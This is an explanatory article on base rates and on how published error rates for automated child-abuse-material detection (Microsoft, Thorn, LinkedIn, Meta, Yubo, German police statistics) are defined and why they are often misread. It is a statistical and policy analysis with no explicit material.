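People who are wrongly flagged often point to how many others have had the same experience. It would be a serious problem if a large share of flags were wrong, but this can happen even when the detector has learned the right category, because so few of the images it checks belong to that category.

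CSAM is rare among the items Microsoft processes. In 2024, according to the European Commission, the company processed 9.6 billion items and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or 2.7 per million. The true proportion may be higher, because Microsoft can count only what its methods find.

At that proportion, 10 million images would include 27 abuse images. A classifier that found 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would make about 24 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so roughly one flag in 400 would be right. If abuse images were ten times as common, about one flag in 40 would be right.

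Now the police run the same classifier on a seized computer where one image in ten is CSAM. Out of every 1,000 images, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about one, so about 99 percent of its flags are right. What the classifier learned hasn't changed since it ran on the messaging service, so the share of its flags that are right in either place doesn't show whether it relies on a proxy.

Thorn says its classifier can be set to 99 percent precision, which the same Commission report explains as "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". With 90 percent recall, both figures can be true only if about one image in ten is CSAM, which may be the case in a test collection. At the proportion Microsoft found, 99 percent precision would require the classifier to flag no more than about one in 40 million harmless images.

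Critics confuse these measures as well. EFF quotes a European commissioner's statement that detectors are "significantly above 90%" accurate, then treats "above 90%" as the false positive rate. At that rate, the software would flag nearly every harmless message. EFF's warning about millions of false flags still holds, because even a rate of one in a thousand would produce a million false flags for every billion harmless messages.

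### What the published error rates count

Several real figures look like answers to the question of how often detectors are wrong. They use very different definitions.

The most striking figure is LinkedIn's 31 confirmed accounts out of 75, which EFF dates to the second half of 2021. Hash matching flagged the accounts, so the figure is not evidence about a classifier.

LinkedIn's 44 unconfirmed accounts in 2021 are also hard to explain as chance matches. LinkedIn used PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool that produces at most one false match in 50 billion, according to an estimate cited by the European Commission. LinkedIn processed about 24 million images from the EU in 2023, and if the volume in 2021 was similar, there should have been almost no chance matches. Perhaps the list of known images contained files that LinkedIn's reviewers did not regard as CSAM, or the estimate came from tests unlike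 real use. The first explanation would be a labelling problem, and a better matching tool would still flag the same files.

Facebook's study of 150 reported accounts measured motives, so every one of the images could have been real CSAM.

Each company also chose its own method for calculating the error rates it sent to the Commission. The table lists those rates beside the other figures.

| Source of the figure | Figure | What it counts |
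|---|---:|---|
| LinkedIn, late 2021 | 31 of 75 accounts | Accounts in which reviewers confirmed CSAM after hash matches |
| Facebook study | 75% of 150 accounts | Accounts that shared material without malice |
| Google, 2024 | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta, 2024 | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
| Yubo, 2024 | 13% | Automatically flagged cases in which moderators took no action |
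| Germany, 2024 | 52% | NCMEC reports that were criminally relevant under German law |

Meta's rate includes only errors that users appealed and Meta corrected. In 2024, users appealed decisions on about 76,900 of 1.5 million items, and Meta restored about 1,800, or 0.12 percent of the 1.5 million. Fewer appeals, stricter appeals staff or better detection could each explain the fall from 0.32 percent in 2023.

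Yubo, a social app, is the only company whose published error rate covers material that had not already been catalogued. That rate fell from 20 percent in 2023 to 13 percent in 2024. It covers both new CSAM and grooming (attempts to solicit children), and 3,742 of Yubo's 4,484 cases in 2024 were solicitation. Elsewhere the Commission gives the accuracy of Yubo's text-based grooming detection as 87 percent, which matches a 13 percent error rate. The published rate may therefore describe only text detection, not image detection.

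The other two companies provide even less evidence. The Commission lists LinkedIn's error rate as 0 percent in both years, based on zero reversals in zero appeals. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, although it had reversed decisions involving 34 items.

Germany's figures come from much later in the process. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a press release from the interior ministry (BMI), the federal police (BKA) and the government's commissioner on child abuse (UBSKM), says that the BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law. A Bundestag paper gives 89,336 relevant reports out of 180,287 for 2023, so the share rose from just under half to just over half.

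That leaves almost 100,000 reports in 2024 that were not criminally relevant in Germany. They can't all be counted as detector errors, because a company may have correctly applied US law or its own broader rules to something German law permits. Some reports concern conversations with children and involve no image, and others may have started with a user's complaint. But the figure does show that a report to the police does not establish that a crime occurred.

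The same mistake is possible with an even smaller number. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA passed on about 16,000 cases to authorities in the German states. Dividing that by the 205,728 reports gives 8 percent, but this may not be the share of reports passed on, because cases and reports are different units. Sweden told the Commission that one police case can combine several reports about the same user, and Germany may well group them too.

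None of these figures gives an image classifier's false positive rate on harmless pictures, and none separates errors on bath photographs, medical pictures or young-looking adults from other errors. Without that breakdown, even a perfectly measured overall rate would be weak evidence about whether the classifier relies on proxies.

European figures may also be interrupted. The EU law permitting voluntary scanning of messages required companies to send the Commission their error rates every year. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* ("Still masses of reports of child abuse"), reported in June that the law had expired, although the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month.
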